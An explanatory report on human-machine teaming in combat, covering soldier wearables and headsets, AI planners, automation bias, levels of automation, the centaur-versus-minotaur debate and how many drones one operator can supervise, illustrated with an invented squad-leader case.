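# Human-machine teaming in combat: workload, trust and reliance on AI direction

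## The equipment, the people and the terms

Human-machine teaming is the military name for work that people and partly autonomous machines do together, each adjusting to what the other does. The machine can be a drone or a ground robot. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) argues that the term should also cover decision-support systems, software that recommends actions a person may accept or reject. Feedback distinguishes a team from a soldier using a tool. An artillery crew knows what its gun can do and, barring accidents, can predict the result. A drone that classifies targets on its own produces information its operator has to take into account, and the operator's next order changes what the drone does. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues base their definition on this feedback in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (2024).

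Crews at consoles have worked this way for decades, especially in air defence. A newer aim is to extend the arrangement to soldiers on foot, who carry a rifle and may be under fire. Most of the design choices that follow address whether a soldier in that position can direct the machines and still catch their mistakes.

### Sensors, headset, voice link, planner

A body sensor measures a soldier's physical condition. The U.S. Army's *System provides critical, real-time health data at Best Squad Competition* describes an earbud-sized transmitter, taped to the chest, that sends physiological data to a handheld receiver for leaders and medics. The U.S. Army's *Delivering on our Commitments using Wearable Hazard Monitoring Technology* describes another wearable, which sends heart rate, breathing rate and core temperature to a command post. These uses are mostly medical. Brim, Thomas and colleagues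 report in *4ID successfully tests new technology to triage and evacuate Soldiers* (2026) that when the 4th Infantry Division tried body-worn sensors in early 2026, the readings went into the division's command software to help medics sort casualties and call for evacuation. Inferring mental strain from the same signals is a further step, and a difficult one, because physical effort such as climbing a hill also raises heart rate.

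The headset displays maps, messages and video in front of the wearer's eyes. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) lists the parts of one US Army prototype: glasses, a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors, a small computer, a battery and a hand controller. At an exercise in Louisiana in August 2025, soldiers used a stand-in for the system to task a drone, pass control of it to one another and watch its live video, according to a photo caption by Montanaro (2025) in *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025*. Another Montanaro caption from the exercise describes a platoon leader using the new device while talking to squad leaders by radio, so the display supplemented the radio rather than replacing it.

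Orders travel the other way over the voice link. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a $100 million contest for software meant to turn a commander's intent "from voice, text, and haptic input into machine execution" (haptic means by touch). Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reports that the head of Rivet, which has supplied the Army with 70 prototype glasses, envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, and the agent commanding the drones.

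That agent would be a planner, which is software that proposes or assigns actions to soldiers and machines. Some planners are language models. Others are optimisers, which search through possible actions for the one that scores highest on an objective somebody set in advance. An optimiser asked for the route with the least time in view of known enemy positions will compare thousands of paths and return the one with the best score. If the score leaves out how much weight a footbridge can bear, that route may well cross a footbridge that is too weak. Ryseff (2024) writes in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that an algorithm can learn how best to achieve an objective, but only people understand which objectives matter and why.

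How well current AI planning tools work depends on the task. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presents COA-GPT, an experimental program for planning "courses of action" (the alternative plans a staff weighs), as a way to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. An officer from a brigade that used AI software in a demanding training rotation in April 2026 told Breaking Defense (2026) that the software had not helped with courses of action, though it could be useful for testing them beforehand. It did help the staff issue a warning order in under half an hour, which left more time for war-gaming. This evidence is limited because it comes from one brigade, but it reflects the experience of people who had to use the output.

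### A squad leader with eight drones

An invented case makes the rest of the subject easier to follow. An infantry squad leader is approaching a farm on foot at dusk with eight soldiers. The leader wears a headset and a chest sensor and directs eight small camera drones by voice. A planner proposes routes and targets, and the leader accepts or rejects each proposal. All the numbers in the case are also invented, but each piece of equipment has a real counterpart in the trials and prototypes above.

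Now follow a single observation from one drone's camera to something the leader does.

1. The drone flies to the farm and searches it without anyone steering. An Army prototype has already done this part. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, reports that it launched itself, flew to the area, searched and sent back the targets it detected with no further human input. With the systems then in use, a soldier had to watch the video.
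2. Recognition software compares a patch of the image with patterns it has learned and outputs a label and a score: vehicle, 0.87.
3. The label and a position go onto a shared map. The Army prototype uses a map application on a handheld device that soldiers already carry.
4. The planner combines the new entry with everything else on the map. It proposes the vehicle as a target, along with a route that stays out of its line of sight.
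5. The headset draws a red marker over the barn and a line along the ground.
6. The leader decides and speaks. The order might send the drone round for another look, or it might nominate the target, which means putting it forward for someone to attack.

A squad leader who tried the Army prototype liked having that last choice. He told Lafontaine it was a "game changer", "especially if you can choose which one to nominate".

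The leader, though, chooses from much less information than the camera recorded. Suppose the object is a tractor with a long boom, half under a tarpaulin. The video shows the boom, the tarpaulin and a man with a bucket. The recognition software reduces this to a label and a score, the map keeps only the label, and the headset shows a red marker identical to the one over a real armoured vehicle two fields away. To tell the two apart, the leader has to stop watching the treeline, open the video and study it for perhaps twenty seconds.

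### What the terms mean

Workload is how much of a person's mental and physical capacity a task takes up, and overload is demand beyond that capacity. If the eight drones between them post four detections a minute, and each takes twenty seconds to check, then checking alone needs eighty seconds of attention in every sixty. (Real workload doesn't add up so neatly. People can walk and listen at once far more easily than they can read two displays at once.)

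Situational awareness, in the standard account by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a squad leader sees a headset marker for an enemy position by a barn, understands that this position and two earlier ones all overlook the road ahead, and expects fire if the squad crosses in the next ten minutes. A headset can greatly improve perception without improving anticipation, so a soldier who sees every marker may still walk onto the road without expecting fire.

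People easily confuse trust with reliance, and many bad conclusions about military software come from doing so. Trust is an attitude towards a machine, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. The distinction owes much to a 2004 review by Lee and See, *Trust in automation*. In their model, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system and mean to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

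The squad leader could therefore trust the planner but ignore it under fire because reading a proposal takes too long, or distrust it but follow its route because there was no chance to work out another. So a programme office cannot tell from high trust scores on a questionnaire what soldiers will do in contact, or from a log of accepted proposals whether anybody believed in them.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. An AI planner might be excellent at choosing routes but poor at choosing targets, or work well in open fields but badly among farm machinery, so a leader who trusts it equally in every situation will sometimes trust it too much or too little. When to trust AI, and when not to, is still an open question for the US Army, whose headquarters lists it in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming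 and the Human-Technology Interface* among the questions it wants researchers to answer.

Automation bias is over-reliance on automation, and it comes in two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the leader accepts the proposal to strike the tractor. An error of omission is missing something the automation failed to flag, as when the leader checks the markers but never looks at a ditch where two riflemen are lying, unflagged by any drone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks, which involved older kinds of automation than today's AI. It also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Errors of omission can last a long time. Lee and See recount that after the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the ship drifted off course for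 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. For example, if the planner's route took the squad through a flooded ditch last week, the leader might reject tonight's route on principle, even though it would have avoided a machine gun. Lee and See give a civilian example from paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined the gains the controllers offered. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, calls automation bias and algorithm aversion core challenges for military AI and finds that researchers have tested neither enough in military decision-support systems.

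Both labels describe errors, so a leader is not biased or averse simply for accepting or rejecting a proposal. To apply either label, an observer needs to know whether the advice was right, and in combat that may never become clear.

### The overloaded checker

The case for adding machines to a squad starts with the problem of overloaded soldiers. Kaushal and colleagues argue that a soldier's mental capacity is limited, and that giving suitable tasks to a computer frees some of it for understanding the enemy and planning. According to Lafontaine, the Army wants automatic target detection partly to reduce fatigue and to let soldiers fight instead of watching video feeds. In November 2026, the Pentagon reported progress on its drone-control software. An officer on the programme said the work would "cut operator workload", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One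 Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), but the department has yet to publish results.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If each check takes twenty seconds, four detections a minute would need eighty seconds of checking every minute, which is impossible. A planner that combines them into one proposal cuts this to twenty. But when shooting starts, checking is among the first things people drop, and they have time only to glance at each proposal. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, three of the sixty they see each hour will be bad.

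Research on other kinds of operator gives good reason to worry that a squad leader will only glance at a machine that needs closer monitoring. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency, roughly a failure to monitor a machine as closely as it needs, occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A squad leader works under these conditions, with a rifle, a radio and eight soldiers to look after. The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and found that simple practice does not overcome it.

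Making the planner more accurate helps less with this than one might expect. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a planner is wrong once in twenty proposals and the leader catches half its mistakes, so one proposal in forty is wrong and gets through. If a new planner is wrong only once in a hundred, but the leader stops looking and catches none of its mistakes, one in a hundred gets through. The squad is still better off, but an official who approved the new planner on the assumption that the leader would go on catching half the mistakes would have expected one in two hundred, half the actual rate.

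Time pressure has no settled effect on reliance, so a busy soldier will not necessarily do what the machine proposes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who work with AI advice, notes that theory predicts more reliance under time pressure, and that some experiments found this while others found less, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. Lee and See's operator, who has no time to engage the automation, would fit the findings of less reliance. The squad leader under fire no longer has time to watch the twenty seconds of video needed to tell the marker on the tractor from the one on the real armoured vehicle two fields away. The leader may approve the strike on the tractor without looking, or may ignore the planner and miss its warning about the armoured vehicle.

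## Deciding what the machine may advise and what it may order

The squad leader has to check targets under fire because the designer decided much earlier that the planner would propose them. The designer could instead have limited the planner to mapping what the drones saw, or let it send its choice straight to a mortar crew.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard framework for this choice. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The designer sets the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. At a low level of the deciding stage, the machine lists options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless a person vetoes it, and at the top level it acts without human input.

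At the farm, where the "vehicle" is really a tractor, the settings look like this.

| Stage | What happens | Present setting | A higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Eight drones film the farm | High: they search without steering | They also choose where to search |
| Analysing | Software labels the tractor "vehicle, 0.87" and maps it | High: labels reach the map unchecked | Software also removes objects with low scores |
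| Deciding | The planner proposes a target and a route | Middle: the leader accepts or rejects | The proposal stands unless the leader objects within ten seconds |
| Acting | The squad moves and somebody attacks the target | Low: people do both | An armed drone attacks |

A designer can automate one stage of a task heavily without doing the same at the next. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its software does most of the gathering, analysing and choosing, but a person controls whether a given action goes ahead. For lethal decisions, the paper recommends automating gathering and analysing heavily if the software is reliable, automating choosing only moderately, and having a person make the final choice.

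### What wrong advice costs

The main evidence for that advice is an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, also from 2007. Participants used a map of a simulated battlefield to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. An information aid listed possible pairings, with facts such as the distance between the two units, and left the choice to the participant. Of the three decision aids, one ranked every pairing, one showed the top three, and one showed only the best. The decision aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

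When the advice was right, all the aids made choices more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and the one that gave the single best choice helped most. Correct decision aids also made people faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. The fall was worse when the aids were 80% reliable than when they were 60% reliable, presumably because people who seldom saw a mistake had stopped looking for one. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that Crocoll and Coury found a similar difference in an air-defence task in 1990.

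These results fit the recommendation of "moderate" decision automation less well than they seem to. Ranking every pairing is about the mildest form of decision aid, yet it still caused the harm. So a designer who replaces the planner's single proposal with three options shouldn't expect the change to protect the squad. The information aid, by contrast, assigned no values to the options, so participants had to work out for themselves which was best.

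The results also do not show that decision aids are worse overall, because that depends on how often their advice is right. As an invented example, suppose people choose correctly 85% of the time with an information aid. With a decision aid, they choose correctly 95% of the time when its advice is right and 50% when it is wrong. If the advice is right four times in five, the decision aid gives 86% overall, about the same as the information aid. If it is right nineteen times in twenty, the decision aid gives about 93%, which is clearly better. Over half of the remaining errors in the first case, and over a third in the second, would occur when the advice was wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences, which could range from a five-minute delay on a poor route to a strike on a farmer.

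The finding that information aids are fairly safe may not extend to markers in a headset. The aid in the experiment left the underlying facts in view. The red marker on the barn also counts as a product of the analysing stage, but it shows neither the score nor the picture behind it, so a leader who sees only the marker has very little to reason from. The designer could keep more of the information aid's safety by attaching a still image and the score to each marker, though this would add some clutter to the display.

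A planner can fail by giving wrong advice or by stopping altogether, for example when the radio link drops while the squad is crossing a field. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments covered both routine performance and performance after this second kind of failure. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from less automation to more, ranked the results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51), but also with worse performance when people had to take over by hand (−0.34) and poorer situational awareness (−0.29). Workload tended to fall as automation increased, though two experiments found a strong rise.

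The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared automating analysis with automating decisions, where the figures were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over. Only two of the six seem to have measured takeover, so the size of that effect is uncertain, but the boundary between analysing and deciding is still a good place for caution. The meta-analysis also does not support the idea of a safe middle level, because each added step of automation brought some benefit and some added risk.

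How far these findings apply to a squad is debatable. Most of the 18 experiments used students at simulators, although the few with experts showed the same trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic, Kaber, that models built on stages of human information processing may describe operators in complex systems poorly, and that designers need research closer to real workplaces. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the framework, arguing that adjustments to the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. The framework is still useful to a programme office for laying out the options, but measuring the size of the effect on tired infantry sergeants requires a trial with them.

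In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots did a simulated targeting task by hand, with full automation, or with partial automation, in which a computer found and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This is a performance reason to keep a person at the last stage, separate from any legal or moral reason.

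### The argument that machines will end up in charge

All of this assumes that a person commands the machine and decides how much to delegate to it. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, named that arrangement "centaur warfighting", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse to be more common. In their minotaur teams, named after the creature with a bull's head and a human body, the AI chooses targets and sets goals while people carry, load, climb and shoot.

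They argued that software was already good at identifying and prioritising targets, while robots still struggled with mud, snow, rubble and tasks that need hands. An army that automates whatever is easiest will therefore automate soldiers' thinking before their physical work. In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm already decides what a worker should fetch and from which shelf, and the worker could not find the item without it. They also argued that if a computer can allocate targets faster than a staff can, the side that lets it do so gains an advantage, and the other side has to follow. Formal authority may not matter much, because a soldier will seldom overrule a battlefield assistant that is usually right and draws on many more sensors, which gives its advice the force of an order.

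The squad at the farm already fits the first step fairly well, since drones and software do the searching and eight people do the walking. But the warehouse comparison is weaker than it looks, because the warehouse algorithm assigned each item its shelf, while the planner's only information about the tractor comes from a camera and a label, and an enemy may be hiding. Sparrow and Henschke partly answer this by pointing out that context can make targeting simple, since in some battles every enemy tank or submarine in an area is a legitimate target. That is plausible at sea or in open desert, but much less helpful at a farm where people are still feeding animals.

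They also concede that real war is harder to represent than a wargame, so machines do not yet outperform people at directing it. This matters for their forecast of AI generals, which depends on better simulations, but not for their forecast about squads, because a planner can be useful and persuasive without simulating a whole war.

The step from advice to orders is the strongest part of the case and the easiest to overstate. People show automation bias, as Rovira's participants did when they followed bad recommendations, but they also reject good advice, and time pressure can increase or reduce reliance. The machine also has only a partial advantage in what it can see. It can see over the barn, but the leader may know that the squad's machine gunner has a twisted ankle and can't run. A leader with information of that kind is right to overrule the planner.

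The pressure for speed is strongest where seconds decide the outcome, as in defence against rockets. A squad approaching a farm at dusk can often wait and look again. The competitive argument is therefore a better forecast for some kinds of fighting than for others, and Sparrow and Henschke cite no battle in which a minotaur force beat a centaur force.

According to Sparrow and Henschke, Scharre argues for centaurs because AI is weak in complex and unexpected situations and in moral judgment. Scharre and Sparrow debated the question in June 2023 on a US Army War College podcast, "AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs". Much of the disagreement is about where to draw the boundary of the team, as Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge. A human captain may supervise an AI that directs a squad, which makes the squad a minotaur and the company a centaur. The captain's supervision may be real but still not help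 a sergeant who has just received a bad route from the AI.

In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a later discussion between Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, Sparrow argues that commands such as "occupy this territory" or "win this war" are the wrong level of decision to give a machine. A computer cannot stand trial for war crimes or explain a death to a soldier's family. Henschke describes the minotaur idea as mainly about strategic decisions, although the original article also applied it to infantry squads. He and Sparrow do not seem to agree on which decisions would go to the machine first.

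Sparrow and Henschke worry that a machine with power over soldiers' lives treats people as mere means. They acknowledge that human commanders also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist, but they still see something wrong with giving a machine that authority. They expect the law to assign blame to a person further up the chain of command.

### Would soldiers accept it?

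In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow examined what shapes future officers' trust in military AI. Researchers often assume that junior personnel will trust it because they grew up with computers. The study distinguished between AI used for tactical and strategic decisions, and between human and machine oversight. According to Lushenko's later summary of one result, cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions.

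Older officers seem warier. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members questioned the merits of teaming with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the regulation around it. In the discussion with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko adds that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they do not trust, because their institution regards those capabilities as decisive. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) surveyed cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, and describe the data on how algorithmic combat affects military personnel as limited.

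These findings concern trust and don't show what a cadet would do when a planner orders a squad across a road. The training result should also make an approving official a little uneasy, because if instruction can raise trust in machine direction, it can do so whether or not the machine is reliable. Sparrow suggests following aviation by teaching people that their instruments may be wrong and maintaining the manual skills they need to check them. Someone who has never planned a route without the planner will have trouble recognising a bad route.

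### What a gun crew can refuse

Software that pairs targets with weapons is already in use, so the reversal of roles partly concerns existing equipment. Sparrow and Henschke cite a May 2022 report in *The Times* about "Uber-style" technology in Ukraine. The software, GIS Arta, matches a target with artillery that can reach it, roughly as a taxi app matches a passenger with a car. Fire Weaver, from the Israeli company Rafael, also selects a shooter for each target.

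Letting a machine assign targets can improve coordination. When ten targets appear and six guns are in range, people with radios may send three guns after the same vehicle and none after the next. It is harder to say what remains for a person to decide. C-RAM, a computer-controlled gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, can engage without supervision, but US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that operators seldom contradict the machine in practice, which would already make C-RAM a minotaur, a team in which the machine directs the people.

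A right to refuse is also only as useful as the information that comes with it. Suppose the planner assigns the tractor to a mortar crew two kilometres away, who receive only a grid reference. The crew can decline if they are out of ammunition or know that friendly troops are close to the spot, but they have no way of knowing that the target is a tractor. Only the squad leader could discover that, by opening the video. If the assignment bypasses the leader, the mistake will get through even if everyone in the chain has a veto.

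When a supplier promises human control, an official should ask who can refuse which part of the assignment, what that person can see, and what the software does after a refusal. The software might cancel the attack, or it might pass the same target to another gun.

### Choosing between advice, veto and order

The evidence favours having the machine advise on targets rather than give orders, preferably by showing the object and its surroundings before it recommends anything. The harm from a mistake is permanent, the leader may know things the planner doesn't, and people tend to follow a ranked recommendation even when it is wrong. Reviewing advice takes time, so if the leader can't spend twenty seconds on each target, the planner should propose fewer, because approving a target without looking at it doesn't guard against mistakes.

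Letting the machine act unless vetoed suits decisions that are frequent, minor and reversible. When a drone's battery runs low, the planner can send a replacement and notify the leader, who will rarely object. This saves the leader a great deal of attention, but it treats silence as consent, even when the leader is taking cover and hasn't read the message. That is tolerable for replacing a drone but a bad way to approve a strike. Defence against rockets is the difficult exception, because waiting for approval may mean being hit.

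Machine orders make sense where a delay would do more harm than a false alarm. If a sensor detects incoming mortar fire, the order to take cover should reach every headset at once, without human approval. A false alarm delays the squad by a few seconds, but frequent ones make soldiers less willing to obey the next warning. There is also a case for machine orders where many units must follow one plan, as when guns divide up targets. In those cases, the software must let units refuse an assignment, and a named officer must be accountable for the assignments it makes.

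One planner can use all three settings, even within a single proposal. At the farm, it might move the drones unless the leader objects, offer a route as advice, and show the suspected vehicle without recommending an attack. The leader then has to remember, under fire, which rule applies to which message. The headset could give each kind of message its own sound or colour to help. If the link fails, the squad has to go back to doing everything by hand. Heavily assisted people did worst in that condition in the experiments, so the squad needs to have practised it.

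## Working out how many machines one soldier can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable standard. A rough estimate needs only two measurements. Neglect time is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance falls below the standard. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to restore that performance, including working out what is wrong.

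Suppose each of the squad's drones can search for 120 seconds before it needs help, perhaps because it has lost its satellite position or run out of ground to cover, and the leader needs 15 seconds to deal with it. In the 120 seconds that one drone looks after itself, the leader can help eight others. Counting the first drone as well, that makes nine:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 15 + 1 = 9

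A drone that someone flies by hand has a neglect time near zero, so its fan-out is one. According to *GURU* (2026), US civil rules also limit a person to flying one small drone at a time unless they have a waiver. Better autonomy raises fan-out by lengthening neglect time, and a better interface raises it by shortening interaction time.

Nine drones is a ceiling because they would take all of the leader's time. Even the squad's eight would take 120 of every 135 seconds, or 89%. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within 70% would limit the leader to six drones. If the rifle, the radio and eight soldiers leave only a third of each minute for drones, the leader can run three.

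### Drones that wait for help

The formula assumes that a drone gets help the moment it needs it. In practice it may have to wait, either because the leader is busy with another drone or because the leader hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. If each drone waits 15 seconds on average, the estimate falls from nine to five:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 120 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 5

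In a test of the idea, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four highly automated drones in a simulated attack on air defences. They had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Allowing for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. Operators not noticing that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

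The 36% cut occurred with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, so people still overlooked drones in trouble even with heavy automation. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to reschedule them. Its users kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so comparisons between versions are weak, but a planner that keeps offering the squad leader small improvements could plausibly have the same effect.

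Waiting time also depends on the number of drones, which the designer is trying to work out. A waiting time measured with four drones will probably be too low for eight. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many drones a person can control.

### What the formula leaves out

Both versions treat the machines as identical and independent. But the Pentagon wants one operator to command mixed fleets, and two drones that have to watch opposite sides of the same barn are not independent. Both versions also use averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots learning manual tasks, estimates that ten robots would keep one person busy between 9% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once. Three drones may need the squad leader in the same ten seconds, just as a firefight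 starts.

The most serious omission for the squad is the work created by a drone that is working properly. In the earlier example, each drone posted a detection about every two minutes, and each detection took 20 seconds to check. If the 15 seconds covers only keeping the drone on course, checking detections raises the attention each drone needs to about 37 seconds in every 135. The leader could then supervise at most three drones, even with no other tasks.

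Neglect time also varies with the number of machines a person supervises, so it is not a fixed property of the drone either. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had 12 people use two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze before it "blew up". People with few robots tended to micromanage them, which made neglect times look short, while those with more robots left them alone for longer. Robot teams of six and eight collected more objects than smaller teams but also lost more robots when time ran out. The best results came with four to six.

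None of the four prediction methods in that study consistently found this range. The simple formula gave higher answers when the researchers took their measurements from larger teams. The version with waiting time gave steadier answers, but they were too low, possibly because it counts all waiting as lost time even though the operator may spend some of it usefully on another robot. A designer could use the formula to rule out an absurd number of drones, but would need a trial to choose between four and six.

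In *FleetScape*, a headset experiment, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the calculated limit and what people could manage. They estimated that a drone inspecting buildings would need attention every 263 seconds, for about 24.8 seconds each time. Because the 263 seconds covered the whole interval between interventions, they divided it by 24.8 without adding one, and got 10.6 drones. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. The researchers paused the simulation to ask what state the drones were in, why any had stopped and what would happen next. The pilots' scores, out of 1, fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen, so nearly all the loss of awareness happened below the calculated limit.

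The pilots still inspected more points in total with more drones. The totals were about 200 with five drones, 380 with ten and 480 with fifteen, calculated by multiplying the average per drone by the size of the fleet. So the right number depends on whether the commander cares more about covering ground or about knowing which drone is in trouble. One pilot found five comfortable and ten difficult, and said, "15 I only do in a simulator". Xu and colleagues treat five to ten as the practical range, which applies to people working in a quiet room with no other job.

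### One commander and a hundred robots

A person can direct far more machines by giving one order to a whole group, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains. If each 15-second order goes to four drones, the squad leader can direct nine groups instead of nine drones, or 36 drones in total. This works only while all four drones in a group need the same order.

The largest field test of this approach came from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. The swarm combined small flying drones with ground robots. Its commander worked indoors, wearing a virtual-reality headset, and could not see the vehicles directly.

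Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. The commander decided when to start each phase but did not steer the vehicles. The commander gave extra orders by choosing from a menu of preset tactics, such as surveying a building. Software could then pick nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compared the job to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments to it.

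The researchers tracked workload with a chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter, which recorded signals such as heart rate and speech. An algorithm used these signals to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale up to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. They had no eye tracker that worked with the headset, so they estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. This is an important gap because much of a swarm commander's work is visual.

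Overload accounted for 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, and occurred in eight of the twelve shifts with data. The longest spell lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, which is short in a three-hour shift but long enough for a squad to lose a firefight. That spell came during a communications failure, when the commander had only 30 simulated vehicles, so swarm size was not the main problem. Overload was more common in some periods. On the day visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch everything at once, and 16% of estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload.

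The figure of 100 also needs qualifying because it includes simulated vehicles. On the visitors' day, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift, some of them simulated. The next day, one commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at once, all of them simulated. The team deployed its largest physical swarm, 140 vehicles, during a shift in which two commanders divided the town between them.

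Those two were the only commanders in the study, and both had helped develop the system. They also had a crew to change batteries, watch for safety problems and handle the vehicles. The shifts differed in weather, mission plan, commander and number of vehicles, so the results can't isolate the effect of swarm size. The exercise does show that trained experts can direct very large groups through preset plays, with workload mostly in the normal range.

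It is much less informative about the tractor at the farm. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and bombs, so software could recognise them easily. Adams and colleagues expect that mistaken identifications or live video could increase workload. In earlier exercises, video had been of little use outdoors because of poor images and limited bandwidth. Both commanders said that workload rose when they had to choose individual vehicles. One felt "red lined" when the software's automatic choices were untrustworthy and they had to pick vehicles by hand for every order. The squad leader would be in much the same position whenever a detection looked doubtful and a particular drone had to go back for another look.

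### When the number changes

*From One to Many* (2024) reports that larger groups of active robots feel harder to manage, particularly in longer sessions. One way to help an overloaded leader is therefore to take away some drones, though this may not fully relieve the overload.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, ran two online studies with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Compared with seeing two clips in a row with the same number of drones, workload was generally the same or higher when a clip had two fewer drones than the one before, and generally the same or lower when it had two more. These effects weakened with changes of four drones and disappeared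 with changes of eight or more.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large jump resets people mentally, and that designers might use one deliberately to clear leftover workload. Trying this on a squad leader would be risky, because participants described large jumps as disorienting or even panic-inducing, and their accuracy fell after large increases. The paper reports no significance tests, and participants may have kept each rating close to their previous one. They also only monitored, without giving orders or solving problems. The finding of leftover workload gives planners a reason not to assume that a leader who goes from eight drones to six recovers at once, but it can't show how long recovery takes in the field.

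### Asking people how hard they worked

Ratings like these are the usual way to measure workload, and the most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, a person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the task went. In the original method, the person also compares these six dimensions in pairs, choosing which of the two contributed more to the workload, and the answers become weights in an overall score. Many researchers skip the weights and simply average the six ratings.

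An average workload score can hide the source of the workload, which a designer needs to know. A soldier carrying ammunition uphill might rate physical demand and effort at 90 and everything else at 30. A leader supervising too many drones might give the 90s to mental demand and time pressure instead. Both average 50, but only the leader would benefit from having fewer drones.

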